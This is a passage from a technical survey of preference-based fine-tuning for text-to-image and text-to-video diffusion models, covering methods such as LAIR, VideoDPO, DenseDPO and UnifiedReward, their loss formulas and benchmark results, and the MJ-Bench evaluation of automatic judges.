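The scores are also less noisy than the clicks. A single click can reflect one person's taste, an unstated interpretation of the prompt, or an accident. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) reports an experiment in which minority preferences in such data harmed the tuned generator. PickScore was trained on hundreds of thousands of clicks, so one odd choice hardly affects its scores. It may have memorized some clicks, though, because its training data came from an earlier release of Pick-a-Pic that probably shares many images with v2.

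PickScore's mistakes are harder to average out than users' mistakes. When one user clicks the wrong image, thousands of other clicks dilute the error. If PickScore overrates a certain kind of picture, it does so in all 59,000 lists, and the generator learns the error as if it were a preference. PickScore disagreed with nearly three in ten user choices on unseen prompts. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these disagreements are noise that rescoring removes and which are cases where the user noticed something PickScore missed.

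*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) also rescores Pick-a-Pic v2 with a preference metric, but by default keeps only the 500 highest-scoring images as examples to imitate. LAIR keeps weak images too, because it learns from comparing the images within each list.

### Weights, loss and targets

LAIR first turns the scores in a list of $N$ images into shares that add up to 1, and then subtracts the average share:

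$$p_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}, \qquad w_i = p_i - \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $r_i$ is the PickScore of image $i$, and $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how strongly the best image dominates. At $\tau = 1$, the share $p_i$ is the chance that people would pick image $i$ as the best of the $N$, under the Bradley-Terry model's extension to longer lists. The weight $w_i$ is positive for images that do better than a random pick and negative for the rest.

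Write $g_i$ for the implicit reward of image $i$: the frozen generator's denoising error minus the tuned generator's. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_i w_i\, g_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i g_i^2\right]$$

The first sum trains the generator to denoise images with positive weights better than the frozen copy does, and images with negative weights worse. The second is a penalty that grows with the square of any change, in either direction. For a single image, the slope of the loss is $-w_i + 2\lambda g_i/N$, which is zero at

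$$g_i^* = \frac{N}{2\lambda}\,w_i$$

The table shows this calculation for the bicycle prompt with the settings Wang and colleagues used for SDXL, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.00025$.

| Image | PickScore | Share $p_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Target $g_i^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 22.5 | 0.711 | 0.461 | 3,686 |
| $C$ | 21.9 | 0.214 | −0.036 | −287 |
| $B$ | 21.3 | 0.064 | −0.186 | −1,484 |
| $D$ | 20.4 | 0.011 | −0.239 | −1,915 |

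The push away from $C$ is now less than a sixth of the push away from $D$. At $\tau = 1$, $C$ would have a small positive weight of 0.028. At $\tau = 0.05$, which Wang and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, $A$ gets nearly the whole share, and the other three images each have a weight of −0.25. A low temperature therefore discards most of the information about the gaps, unless the leading images are within about a tenth of a point of each other.

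Each target is finite because the benefit grows in proportion to $g_i$ while the penalty grows with its square. The pairwise DPO loss has no such penalty, so it keeps decreasing as the gap widens.

CaPO also sets finite targets. With two images and $\tau = 1$, LAIR's target gap is $(2p-1)/\lambda$, where $p$ is the scorer's predicted chance that the winner is preferred, and CaPO's is $(2p-1)/\beta$. Unlike CaPO, LAIR also sets a target for each image, which discourages the generator from getting worse at both images, something DPO allows. The weights add up to zero, so an equal drift on every image leaves the first sum in the loss unchanged but raises the penalty.

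Some finite targets can't be reached. If the squared error is summed over all the numbers in the generator's compressed picture, as the formula is written, the target for $A$ is an improvement of 0.056 for each of SDXL's 65,536 numbers. That is nearly half of the 0.120 error in the earlier DPO example. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers per picture, so the target for a clear winner in a list of 30 is an improvement of 3.5 per number. Even a generator that predicted no noise at all would have an error of only about 1, so this target can't stop the generator from moving further. The targets for losers never go below $-1/(2\lambda)$, or −2,000, which is about −0.12 per number. The penalty therefore probably limits how far the generator moves away from bad images more than how far it moves towards good ones.

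Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far the tuned generator's distribution can drift from the base model's. They describe it as a guide and not a guarantee, since it assumes that the range of implicit rewards within a list also holds for every image the generator could produce. The bound grows with the list length $N$, so they suggest adjusting $\lambda$ to $N$. In their experiments, however, they used the same $\lambda$ for lists of up to 10 images and lists of up to 30.

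### Training and cost

Wang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,300 steps on lists of up to 30 images. They tuned SDXL for 1,500 steps and limited its lists to 10 images to save memory. If each list counts as one item in the batch, both runs went through the prompts a little more than once. Training took about 24 A100 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 140 for SDXL.

Karthik and colleagues report that RankDPO took 128 GPU-hours on SDXL, not counting the 240 for Syn-Pic, and that diffusion DPO on the human labels took 720. LAIR took about as long as RankDPO and about a fifth as long as diffusion DPO.

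### Results on preference scores

Wang and colleagues generated five images for each of the 1,632 Parti prompts and averaged the scores. The aesthetic column comes from a predictor that doesn't use the prompt. InPO is a preference method that searches for the noisy versions of an image most relevant to the preference. The DPO and InPO models are the ones their developers released.

| Generator | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
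|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 21.243 | 0.2738 | 5.360 | 0.3322 | 0.165 |
| with DPO | 21.497 | 0.2773 | 5.445 | 0.3373 | 0.354 |
| with InPO | 21.735 | 0.2842 | 5.613 | 0.3457 | 0.720 |
| with LAIR | 21.992 | 0.2860 | 5.671 | 0.3485 | 0.811 |
| SDXL, untuned | 22.425 | 0.2843 | 5.809 | 0.356 | 0.776 |
| with DPO | 22.693 | 0.2894 | 5.824 | 0.365 | 1.066 |
| with InPO | 22.723 | 0.2908 | 5.872 | 0.359 | 1.045 |
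| with LAIR | 22.765 | 0.2920 | 5.845 | 0.366 | 1.104 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LAIR scores 0.495 PickScore points higher than DPO, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 62%. On SDXL it scores 0.072 points higher, or about 52%. The pattern was similar on 3,200 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. The lead may be smaller on SDXL partly because the model can learn less from Pick-a-Pic's images, most of which its own images already match or beat. The shorter lists may also have contributed.

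In tests by Lee and colleagues, SDXL reached a PickScore of 22.83 after CaPO training on its own images, ranked by PickScore. Their figure for DPO on human labels, 22.71, is very close to the 22.693 above, so the two sets of tests seem comparable. A better source of images may therefore matter as much for SDXL as the choice between these two losses.

LAIR was trained on labels from PickScore, so its higher PickScore is the least surprising gain in the table. Wang and colleagues stress that ImageReward, which was not used in training, also rose, from 0.165 to 0.811 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward has different annotators and a different underlying network, but it also predicts human preferences for generated images and may share some of PickScore's biases. The paper reports no human comparison. For CaPO, the scorers predicted clearly larger gains than people noticed, and the same could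 be true here.

Wang and colleagues also tested image editing. They added noise to an existing picture and let the generator denoise it with a new prompt. Over 1,000 edits, SDXL tuned with LAIR beat untuned SDXL 86.4% of the time on PickScore and 77.5% on the CLIP score, compared with 81.2% and 71.6% for DPO. They decided each win by the average score of five edits, so a small advantage produces a higher win rate than it would if they had compared single images.

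### Results on GenEval

GenEval, which uses no preference scorer, is the best check on these gains. Wang and colleagues took the results for the other methods from a 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues, who used the same official code.

| Test | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5, DPO | SD 1.5, LAIR | SDXL | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, LAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 42.42 | 43.28 | 51.44 | 55.05 | 57.23 | 59.16 |
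| Single object | 95.62 | 98.12 | 99.38 | 97.50 | 98.75 | 100.00 |
| Two objects | 39.14 | 38.38 | 59.85 | 70.96 | 80.56 | 82.58 |
| Counting | 36.56 | 35.00 | 45.62 | 42.81 | 45.62 | 39.69 |
| Colours | 74.47 | 77.39 | 84.31 | 88.30 | 86.70 | 90.96 |
| Position | 3.50 | 4.75 | 6.25 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 13.50 |
| Colour attribution | 5.25 | 6.00 | 13.25 | 21.00 | 20.75 | 28.25 |

The 9-point rise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is large, and the next best method in the comparison reached 45.82. PickScore doesn't measure prompt-following separately, so the gain suggests that its rankings reflect missing objects and wrong colours, at least when the images in a list differ widely in quality.

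SDXL improved by 4.11 points overall, but its counting score fell from 42.81 to 39.69. The counting test uses 320 images, so this is a drop from 137 correct images to 127 and could be chance. By contrast, RankDPO and CaPO both raised SDXL's counting score. Both used VQAScore among their labellers, while LAIR used only PickScore.

### Order against magnitude

LAIR uses the size of the gaps between scores, which RankDPO discards. To test how much this matters, Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on altered versions of the same scores. In the rank-only version, they replaced the scores with evenly spaced values from 1 for the best image to 0 for the worst. In the top-1 version, the best image got 1 and the rest got 0. The first row of the table is their own version of RankDPO, and the last column gives the rise in PickScore as a share of full LAIR's rise.

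| Training signal | PickScore | ImageReward | Share of the PickScore gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankDPO, re-implemented | 21.642 | 0.398 | 53% |
| LAIR, ranks only | 21.726 | 0.579 | 64% |
| LAIR, winner only | 21.935 | 0.780 | 92% |
| LAIR, full scores, $\tau = 0.01$ | 21.936 | 0.775 | 93% |
| LAIR, full scores, $\tau = 1$ | 21.978 | 0.801 | 98% |
| LAIR, full scores, $\tau = 0.05$ | 21.992 | 0.811 | 100% |

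Training with only the information of which image is best gives over 90% of the gain from training with full scores. Full scores did better on all five preference measures, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the gaps between scores help. The advantage is small (0.057 PickScore points) and comes from single training runs with no measure of spread.

The rank-only version did much worse than using the winner alone, even though a full ranking also identifies the winner. The even spacing may explain this, because it treats all the gaps between neighbouring images as equal. If $\tau$ stayed at 0.05, as the description of the experiment implies, each image in a list of 30 has half the share of the one above it. The winner then receives half of the total and the runner-up a quarter, even if the winner is far better. In lists with one outstanding picture, the generator therefore also trains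 towards mediocre images.

With only one scorer, Syn-Pic's win shares rest on the same assumption, since counting wins then gives exactly the rank-only values. With five scorers, the shares can be uneven because the scorers disagree. The re-implemented RankDPO is therefore weak evidence of how the original performs on Syn-Pic, which has five votes and lists of four. Its results do agree with the ablation by Karthik and colleagues, in which the rank discount added almost nothing to plain DPO.

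Longer lists also made little difference. On 100 Parti prompts, LAIR reached a PickScore of 21.886 with lists of two images, 21.909 with up to eight, 21.960 with up to 16 and 21.950 with up to 30. If the untuned generator scores about the same on these prompts as on the full set, lists of two give about nine tenths of the gain that longer lists do, with far fewer images per training step.

Most of LAIR's lead over DPO on human labels must then come from the scorer's labels or from the loss, since both methods use the same images. This removes the main confound in the Syn-Pic and CaPO comparisons. The re-implemented RankDPO beat DPO on human labels by only 0.145 points of PickScore, and LAIR beat it by 0.495. If RankDPO was well tuned, this suggests that the loss matters more than the labels. Training LAIR on the human choices, or plain DPO on pairs relabelled by PickScore, would show which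 matters more, but the paper includes neither experiment.

The penalty strength $\lambda$ mattered more than the temperature or the list length. With $\lambda$ five times smaller, PickScore fell from 21.992 to 21.323, barely above the untuned model's 21.243, even though PickScore had also made the training labels. With $\lambda$ five times larger, it was 21.733. The 21.992 is the result from the full Parti set, not the 100-prompt subset named in the caption, but the same settings gave 21.950 on the subset, so the discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

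### Noisy scores and wrong scores

In an appendix experiment, Wang and colleagues added random noise to every PickScore before training Stable Diffusion 1.5. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the tuned generator's PickScore was 21.871, retaining 84% of the gain achieved without noise. At 1.0 it was 21.759, retaining 69%. ImageReward fell from 0.811 without noise to 0.764 at 0.5 and 0.699 at 1.0, while the CLIP score barely changed.

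Noise at a level of 1.0 would swap $A$ and $C$ in the bicycle list about a third of the time, but $A$ and $D$ only about 7% of the time. It mainly reorders images of similar quality, where a wrong order does little harm. The noise is also independent for every image, so its effects tend to cancel over tens of thousands of lists, much as the errors in individual clicks do. A consistent bias in the scorer wouldn't cancel, and the experiment doesn't test for one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that if the scorer is noisy or doesn't match human preferences well, the tuned generator may not match them either.

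### Diffusion-LPO: ranked lists from human feedback

Diffusion-LPO, the method in *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also trains on lists but keeps the human judgements. It combines users' feedback on a prompt's images into one ranking and fits it with the Plackett-Luce model's series of choices. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the derivation for language models. The awkward constant in DPO cancels at every choice, as it does for a single pair, which leaves

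$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\log\frac{\exp(\beta g_i)}{\sum_{j\ge i}\exp(\beta g_j)}$$

with the images numbered from best to worst. For two images this is the ordinary DPO loss. Like DPO, it uses only the order and keeps falling as the gaps widen, so it has neither LAIR's graded weights nor its finite targets. In return, it needs no scorer to make the labels, and so avoids copying a scorer's biases into the ranking, though it inherits the noise in the clicks. The paper tests the method on image editing and personalized tuning as well as on image generation. Wang and colleagues call Diffusion-LPO the work closest to their own but didn't include it in their comparisons.

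## VideoDPO and later uses in video and released image models

The generators discussed so far make still images. In December 2024, two months after the Syn-Pic preprint, *VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to generators that turn a prompt into a short video. Human labels cost more for video, because an annotator has to watch two clips instead of glancing at two pictures. Video also has qualities that a single frame can't show, such as flicker and movement.

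### A score made of seven parts

Liu and colleagues built OmniScore as a weighted combination of seven measurements, mostly from existing vision models, instead of training a new scorer. The table lists the measurements with invented values from 0 to 1 for two clips of the prompt "a dog runs across a beach". In clip $P$ the dog runs but its legs blur, and in clip $Q$ it hardly moves.

| Part | How it is measured | Weight | $P$ | $Q$ |
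|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion smoothness | A model that predicts in-between frames | 4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Temporal flickering | Difference between successive still frames | 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Subject consistency | Similarity of the subject's features across frames | 4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Imaging quality | A predictor of blur, noise and over-exposure | 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Aesthetic quality | A predictor of how attractive people find a frame | 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
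| Dynamic degree | A model that tracks how far things move | 4 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Match with the prompt | Similarity between text and video features | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Weighted average | | 25 in total | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The clip of the almost motionless dog scores higher, although the prompt asked for a running dog. The first three parts of the score carry nearly half the weight and reward frames that resemble their neighbours, so a still clip does well on all of them. Only the dynamic degree rewards movement. The match with the prompt makes up 4% of the score, while VQAScore makes up a fifth of Syn-Pic's vote count.

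The conference supplement, *VideoDPO* (2025), reports that OmniScore agreed with people's choices 78% of the time on videos that already had human labels.

### Choosing and weighting the pairs

Liu and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from VidProM, a collection of prompts that people wrote for video generators. The generator being tuned made four clips per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring clips formed a preference pair.

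VideoDPO pairs the best clip with the worst from each group of four. With VideoCrafter2, this method had a total score of 81.93 on VBench, a benchmark that rates videos on 16 dimensions of quality and prompt-following. Using all the pairs in each group scored 81.32, pairing the best clip with each of the others scored 80.80, and pairing the worst with each of the others scored 80.73.

The pairs also received unequal weights. Liu and colleagues sorted the scores of all the clips into bins 0.01 wide and recorded the share $p$ of clips in each bin. The weight of a pair is

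$$w = \left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{p(s^w)\,p(s^l)}}\right)^{a}$$

where $s^w$ and $s^l$ are the OmniScores of the winner and loser. The constant $b$ scales all the weights equally, and $a$ sets how strongly rare scores count. Suppose the winner and loser of an ordinary pair both fall in bins that hold 5% of the clips, while those of an unusual pair fall in bins with 2% and 0.5%. The square root is 0.05 for the ordinary pair and 0.01 for the unusual one. With $a = 1$, the unusual pair therefore gets five times the weight.

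The weighting relies on very high and very low scores being rare, so a pair with a wide gap will usually get a large weight. The formula doesn't contain the gap itself, although the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes the method as weighting by score gap. If a prompt is easy and all four clips score unusually well, the best and worst may have nearly equal scores and still get a large weight, because both scores are rare. CaPO's targets avoid this problem because they depend directly on the difference between calibrated scores.

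Discarding the quarter of pairs with the smallest score gaps lowered the VBench total from 81.93 to 81.42, and discarding three quarters lowered it to 80.08, below the untuned generator's 80.44. Liu and colleagues suggest that discarding the pairs also removed too many prompts.

### Three generators on VBench

Liu and colleagues tuned VideoCrafter2, T2V-Turbo and CogVideo with VideoDPO for 3,000 steps each on four A100 GPUs. T2V-Turbo had already been trained with reward gradients. On VideoCrafter2, they also compared VideoDPO with supervised fine-tuning on the winning clips alone and with VADER, which backpropagates a reward model's gradient through the last denoising steps.

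| Generator | VBench total | Quality | Semantics | Dynamic degree | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2, untuned | 80.44 | 82.20 | 73.42 | 42.50 | 20.65 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 78.78 | 79.90 | 74.32 | not given | 20.35 |
| with VADER | 80.59 | 82.46 | 73.09 | not given | 20.62 |
| with VideoDPO | 81.93 | 83.07 | 77.38 | 32.64 | 20.65 |
| T2V-Turbo, untuned | 80.95 | 82.71 | 73.93 | 27.78 | 21.15 |
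| with VideoDPO | 81.80 | 83.80 | 73.81 | 29.86 | 21.18 |
| CogVideo, untuned | 79.30 | 82.35 | 67.10 | 31.25 | 19.81 |
| with VideoDPO | 79.80 | 83.00 | 66.99 | 38.89 | 19.79 |

All three VBench totals rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points. VBench is a lenient test here because Liu and colleagues modelled OmniScore on it and used its measuring tools. PickScore, which was not used in the labelling, changed by at most 0.03.

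VideoCrafter2 gained the most, and it was the only generator that followed prompts better after tuning. Its score for showing the right scene rose from 55.29 to 71.07, and its spatial relations score rose from 35.86 to 48.71. This is surprising because the labels give the prompt so little weight. Its clips also moved much less after tuning, which fits OmniScore's bias towards stillness. But clips from the other two generators moved more, so OmniScore's weights can't be the whole explanation.

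In one ablation, the gain in prompt-following seems to come from the pair weights. With equal weights ($a = 0$), VideoCrafter2's semantics score was 73.32, no better than before tuning, while $a = 0.5$ gave 75.60 and $a = 1$ gave 77.38. The text gives 0.72 as the setting used, but the table marks 1. A separate ablation varied the number of clips per prompt, and its VBench results are the same to two decimals, with two clips matching $a = 0$ and three clips matching $a = 0.5$. Two different experiments are very unlikely to agree so exactly, so at least one table probably contains a copying error. The gain could therefore come from the weights, the extra clips or both.

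The evidence for combining several measurements is stronger. Tuning VideoCrafter2 on only one part of the score left it worse than no tuning. VBench totals were 80.20 after tuning on prompt match, 79.65 on aesthetic quality and 77.05 on subject consistency. Training on subject consistency lowered subject consistency itself, from 96.85 to 94.25. Tamboli and colleagues saw the same effect when they tuned an image generator on PickScore's labels. Pooling 40,000 pairs, 10,000 from each of four measurements, gave a total of only 78.26. Combining the scores before choosing pairs therefore worked much better than pooling pairs chosen by each score separately.

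In a user study in the supplement, ten people watched clips for 20 prompts and chose their favourite from four versions of VideoCrafter2. They picked VideoDPO 46% of the time, VADER 24%, supervised fine-tuning 16% and the untuned generator 14%. The percentages are rough because there were so few prompts, but VideoDPO's lead is large.

### UnifiedReward: two rounds of judging

OmniScore adds up narrow measurements, whereas a vision-language model, which takes in images or video with text and responds in text, can judge a whole clip against its prompt. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind to choose the better of two outputs and to score a single output, and uses both kinds of judgment to build preference pairs.

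1. The generator makes ten candidates for a prompt.
2. UnifiedReward splits them into five pairs and picks the better one in each. The five winners go into one list and the five losers into another.
3. UnifiedReward scores all ten. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser form the preference pair.

Each round can correct errors in the other. A picture with an undeservedly high score can't become the winner if it lost its direct comparison. And if the two best candidates happen to meet in the first round, one lands among the losers, but the second round doesn't select it as the loser because its score is high. The researchers estimate that one judgement takes about a second, so labelling 14,000 prompts one after another, at 15 judgements each, would take about 58 hours.

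They tested each round by tuning SDXL with DPO on pairs chosen in different ways. PickScore uses a different scale here than in other papers, where values are near 22, so the scores can be compared only within the table.

| How the pairs were chosen | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 57.82 | 32.61 | 0.84 |
| Random selection | 58.32 | 31.49 | 0.75 |
| Scores only | 60.89 | 32.56 | 0.94 |
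| Pairwise choices only | 62.94 | 33.14 | 1.01 |
| Both rounds | 68.28 | 34.46 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o as the judge | 59.12 | 32.98 | 0.92 |
| Judge trained on image generation only | 66.12 | 33.46 | 1.04 |

Pairwise choices alone gave about half of the full gain in PickScore, and scores alone gave under a third. GPT-4o, which had no training for this task, did little better than random selection on PickScore but clearly better on the other two measures. All three measures are preference scorers, and UnifiedReward's training data include 25,600 pairs from the Human Preference Dataset, the series that HPSv2's training data come from. This overlap gives UnifiedReward an advantage that GPT-4o lacks.

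For video, UnifiedReward tuned T2V-Turbo on 10,000 pairs made from VideoDPO's prompts. The tuned model's VBench total was 82.10, compared with 81.80 for VideoDPO and 80.95 for the untuned generator. UnifiedReward had an advantage in this comparison because it chose from ten clips per prompt, while VideoDPO chose from four.

The two methods also aren't independent. UnifiedReward's only pairwise training data for generated videos was the 10,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues had released. The UnifiedReward paper describes its training set as human preferences, but OmniScore labelled those pairs. UnifiedReward may therefore have picked up any bias that OmniScore has towards still clips, though it was also trained on human scores for 56,600 single videos.

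### DenseDPO: one label per second

Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) found in *DenseDPO* that people are biased towards still clips too. This is a different team from the one behind HPSv2, though two of its members also worked on Syn-Pic. Video generators make clean slow-motion clips but often spoil fast movement with distorted limbs or flicker, and annotators tend to choose the clean clip. When Wu and colleagues tuned their own generator with ordinary DPO on human labels, its dynamic degree fell from 0.680 to 0.535, as measured by VisionReward, a scorer fine-tuned on human judgements.

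Their remedy begins with how they make the pair. Instead of starting both clips from independent noise, they take a real video $x$ and mix in two different draws of noise,

$$x^0 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^0, \qquad x^1 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^1$$

with $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, and let the generator denoise both. Early denoising steps settle the overall movement, so skipping them gives two clips with the same motion and different details. An annotator can no longer choose the slower one.

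The two clips then match second by second, so each second can have its own label. In over 60% of the human-labelled pairs, each clip was better in some seconds and worse in others. A single label for the whole clip would teach the generator to imitate the winner's bad seconds. DenseDPO instead sums the implicit-reward gaps over the segments, with each segment's label setting the sign of its gap, and puts the sum inside the usual DPO loss.

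One-second segments also made automatic labelling practical. Wu and colleagues gave GPT o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, frames from both clips and asked which had fewer artifacts. They asked again with the clips in reverse order and counted a tie if the answers disagreed, which raised accuracy by about 10%. They then compared o3's choices with their annotators' labels, leaving out the ties, and did the same for four scorers fine-tuned on human judgements of video.

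| Labeller | Agreement on one-second segments | Agreement on five-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o3, majority vote over segments | 70.03% | 70.59% |
| VisionReward | 72.45% | 62.11% |
| VideoReward | 71.89% | 59.65% |
| LiFT | 65.03% | 55.45% |
| GPT o3, shown the whole clip | 70.03% | 53.45% |
| VideoScore | 61.23% | 51.23% |

When GPT o3 judged whole clips, it matched people's preferences little better than chance, but a majority vote over its judgements of one-second segments agreed with people more often than any specialised scorer. The specialised scorers took far more human work. For VideoReward, *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) collected 182,000 annotated comparisons of clips from 12 generators.

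Wu and colleagues then tuned their generator on the different labels and tested it on VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult motion. The scores come from VisionReward. All the tuned versions in the table learned from pairs with matching motion.

| Labels | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
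| VisionReward, whole clips | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| GPT o3, whole clips | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
| GPT o3, each second | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
| People, whole clips | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| People, each second | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| People, each second, 20% of labels flipped | 0.846 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| People, each second, twice as many labels | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.654 | 0.682 |

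Training on GPT o3's labels for each second gave 96% of the gain in visual quality that human labels gave, 88% of the gain in temporal consistency and 77% of the gain in text alignment. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels covered 5.5 times as many videos, 55,000 pairs against 10,000. Doubling the number of human labels widened the gap. The results with GPT o3's labels were almost identical to those with human labels when a fifth of the human labels were deliberately flipped, so the extra videos seem to have made up for only part of GPT o3's errors.

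The comparison with VisionReward is less clear because Wu and colleagues used it to label only whole clips, although it was slightly more accurate than GPT o3 on single seconds. Labelling each second with VisionReward would show how much of GPT o3's advantage came from the judge and how much from the shorter segments. The paper also evaluated generators tuned on automatic labels only by their VisionReward scores, as its user study compared only generators tuned on human labels.

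*Reg-DPO* (2025) uses real videos as winners and generated counterparts as losers, because only 10.9% of its generated data yielded pairs with a clear contrast and a good winner. No person or model has to judge the pairs, but the method assumes that the real video is always better.

### A million pairs from vision-language models

Li et al. applied vision-language labelling on a much larger scale. Their dataset, ViPO, contains a million image pairs and 300,000 video pairs, although one table in the paper gives 30,000 for video. Several vision-language models filtered and labelled the pairs. Each pair belongs to a category, such as text rendering or motion quality, and the labeller judges it on that quality alone. Li et al. wanted to avoid the conflicts in older data. In Pick-a-Pic v2, five scorers all preferred the same image in only 20.79% of pairs, where random votes would agree in about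 6%.

To check the labels, 18 annotators judged 40 image pairs and 20 video pairs per category. The automatic label matched their majority choice on 84.0% of image pairs and 71.7% of video pairs, while the average annotator matched it on 74.9% and 72.2%. On motion quality, the model matched the majority 55.0% of the time and annotators 67.2%, though the model's figure is just 11 of 20 pairs. Li et al. conclude that the labels agree with the majority more consistently than a single person does. They also report that annotators agreed with the majority 87.2% of the time on average, which would reverse that conclusion. The higher figure may count each annotator's own vote as part of the majority.

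Tuning on the video pairs improved Wan2.1, an open video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, on eight of the nine reported VBench-2.0 measures. The score for changing spatial relationships rose from 24.64 to 33.82, and the score for plausible motion from 43.68 to 47.70.

### Who labels the pairs for released image models

Human annotators choose the preference pairs for Qwen-Image, Alibaba's image generator. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the developers generate several images per prompt from different random seeds, and annotators pick the best and the worst or indicate that none is satisfactory. When a prompt comes with a reference image, annotators compare the generated images with it and mark the worst as the loser if it differs significantly from the reference. The reference itself can apparently serve as the winner.

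The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes six candidates per prompt, each graded from 1 to 5. The developers used images graded 4 or 5 as winners and those graded 1 or 2 as losers, and dropped those graded 3. They call this process manual curation, which suggests that people gave the grades. They used DPO mainly to correct structural faults in the images, and also tried running several rounds of DPO and skipping suspect examples that produced unusual gradients.

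Both procedures can reject every image for a prompt, so they don't pick the best of a bad set as a winner, which can happen with Syn-Pic's win shares or CaPO's calibrated scores.

*NextStep-1* (2025) describes a generator that builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. After supervised fine-tuning, the model makes 16 candidates for each prompt, as many as in CaPO, and the developers form a winner-loser pair from them. For a second dataset, the model first reasons about the prompt in words and then generates from the expanded version. Ranking 16 candidates per prompt is much easier for a scorer than for people, so the labels are more likely to be automatic than Qwen-Image's.

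## MJ-Bench: one generator tuned on the feedback of six judges

Developers can check a labeller's accuracy before any generator trains on its labels. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-BENCH*, tested 21 automatic labellers, which they call judges, on image pairs with a known better image. Six of the judges are scorers, including PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. The other 15 are vision-language models, which write down a rating or a choice. The researchers then tuned one generator separately on the labels of six of the 21 judges and ranked the results by eye.

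The paper dates from July 2024, and its strongest judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4V, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus) have all had successors since, so its results are not a guide to today's models.

### Pairs with a checkable reason

Most preference datasets record which image somebody liked, but not why. Chen and colleagues wanted pairs in which one image is better for a reason anyone can check, and people reviewed the selected pairs. MJ-Bench covers alignment (how well the image matches the prompt), safety, image quality and demographic bias.

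The 724 alignment pairs come from the human-labelled datasets behind PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, so these three scorers may have seen some of the pairs in training. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, to check both images in each pair for wrong objects, attributes, actions, counts and positions. They kept a pair if only the loser had such a fault.

For about 100 safety pairs on crime, shocking scenes and disgust, a language model removed the one or two most harmful words from an unsafe prompt, and SDXL generated an image from each version. For another 472 safety pairs, an editing model made the safe version by covering the exposed parts of a sexual image. Some of the prompts for these 472 pairs disguise the sexual content, for instance as a Renaissance painting.

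To test how judges rate image quality, Chen and colleagues blurred 700 good images and used an editing model to distort a face, a limb or an object in 421 more. This area therefore tests whether a judge detects defects rather than its aesthetic preferences.

### Grading with and without ties

Chen and colleagues count a scorer's answer as right only if it scores the better image higher by more than a set threshold. They treat a smaller difference as a tie and report accuracy both with ties counted as wrong and with ties left out.

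Suppose a scorer rates the right image clearly higher in 50 of 100 pairs, rates the wrong one clearly higher in 20, and gives nearly equal scores, a tie, in the other 30. Its accuracy is 50% with ties included and 71% with them excluded. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of pairs that were not ties, here 70%.

Accuracy without ties better indicates how useful a scorer is for making preference pairs, because the usual recipe pairs the best candidate with the worst and so seldom includes near-ties.

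### Changing the person in the picture

To test for bias, Chen and colleagues used pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study, edited to vary the person's age, race and gender. The occupation pictures also vary nationality and religion. A judge sees an occupation and one picture at a time, and it should give every version the same score because none is better than the others.

Suppose four versions of a nurse score 8, 8, 7 and 5. Chen and colleagues measure the spread in three ways:

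- ACC is the share of pairs of versions whose scores differ by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, three of the six pairs pass, so ACC is 50%.
- GES is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Here it is 0.91.
- NDS is 1 minus the standard deviation divided by the mean. Here it is 0.83.

All three metrics measure how much a judge's scores vary with the person shown, but not which group benefits. A judge that gave every image the same score would do perfectly. LLaVA-1.5-7b, a small vision-language model, had the highest ACC of all 21 judges, at 83.7%, but did no better than chance on alignment pairs. A judge that spreads its scores widely will fail the threshold more often.

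### Accuracy by area

The table gives accuracy in percent, first with ties and then without. The last column is ACC. The row for open vision-language models is the plain average of the 11 tested.

| Judge | Alignment | Quality | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.1 / 59.5 | 34.4 / 68.4 | 12.7 / 33.3 | 57.4 |
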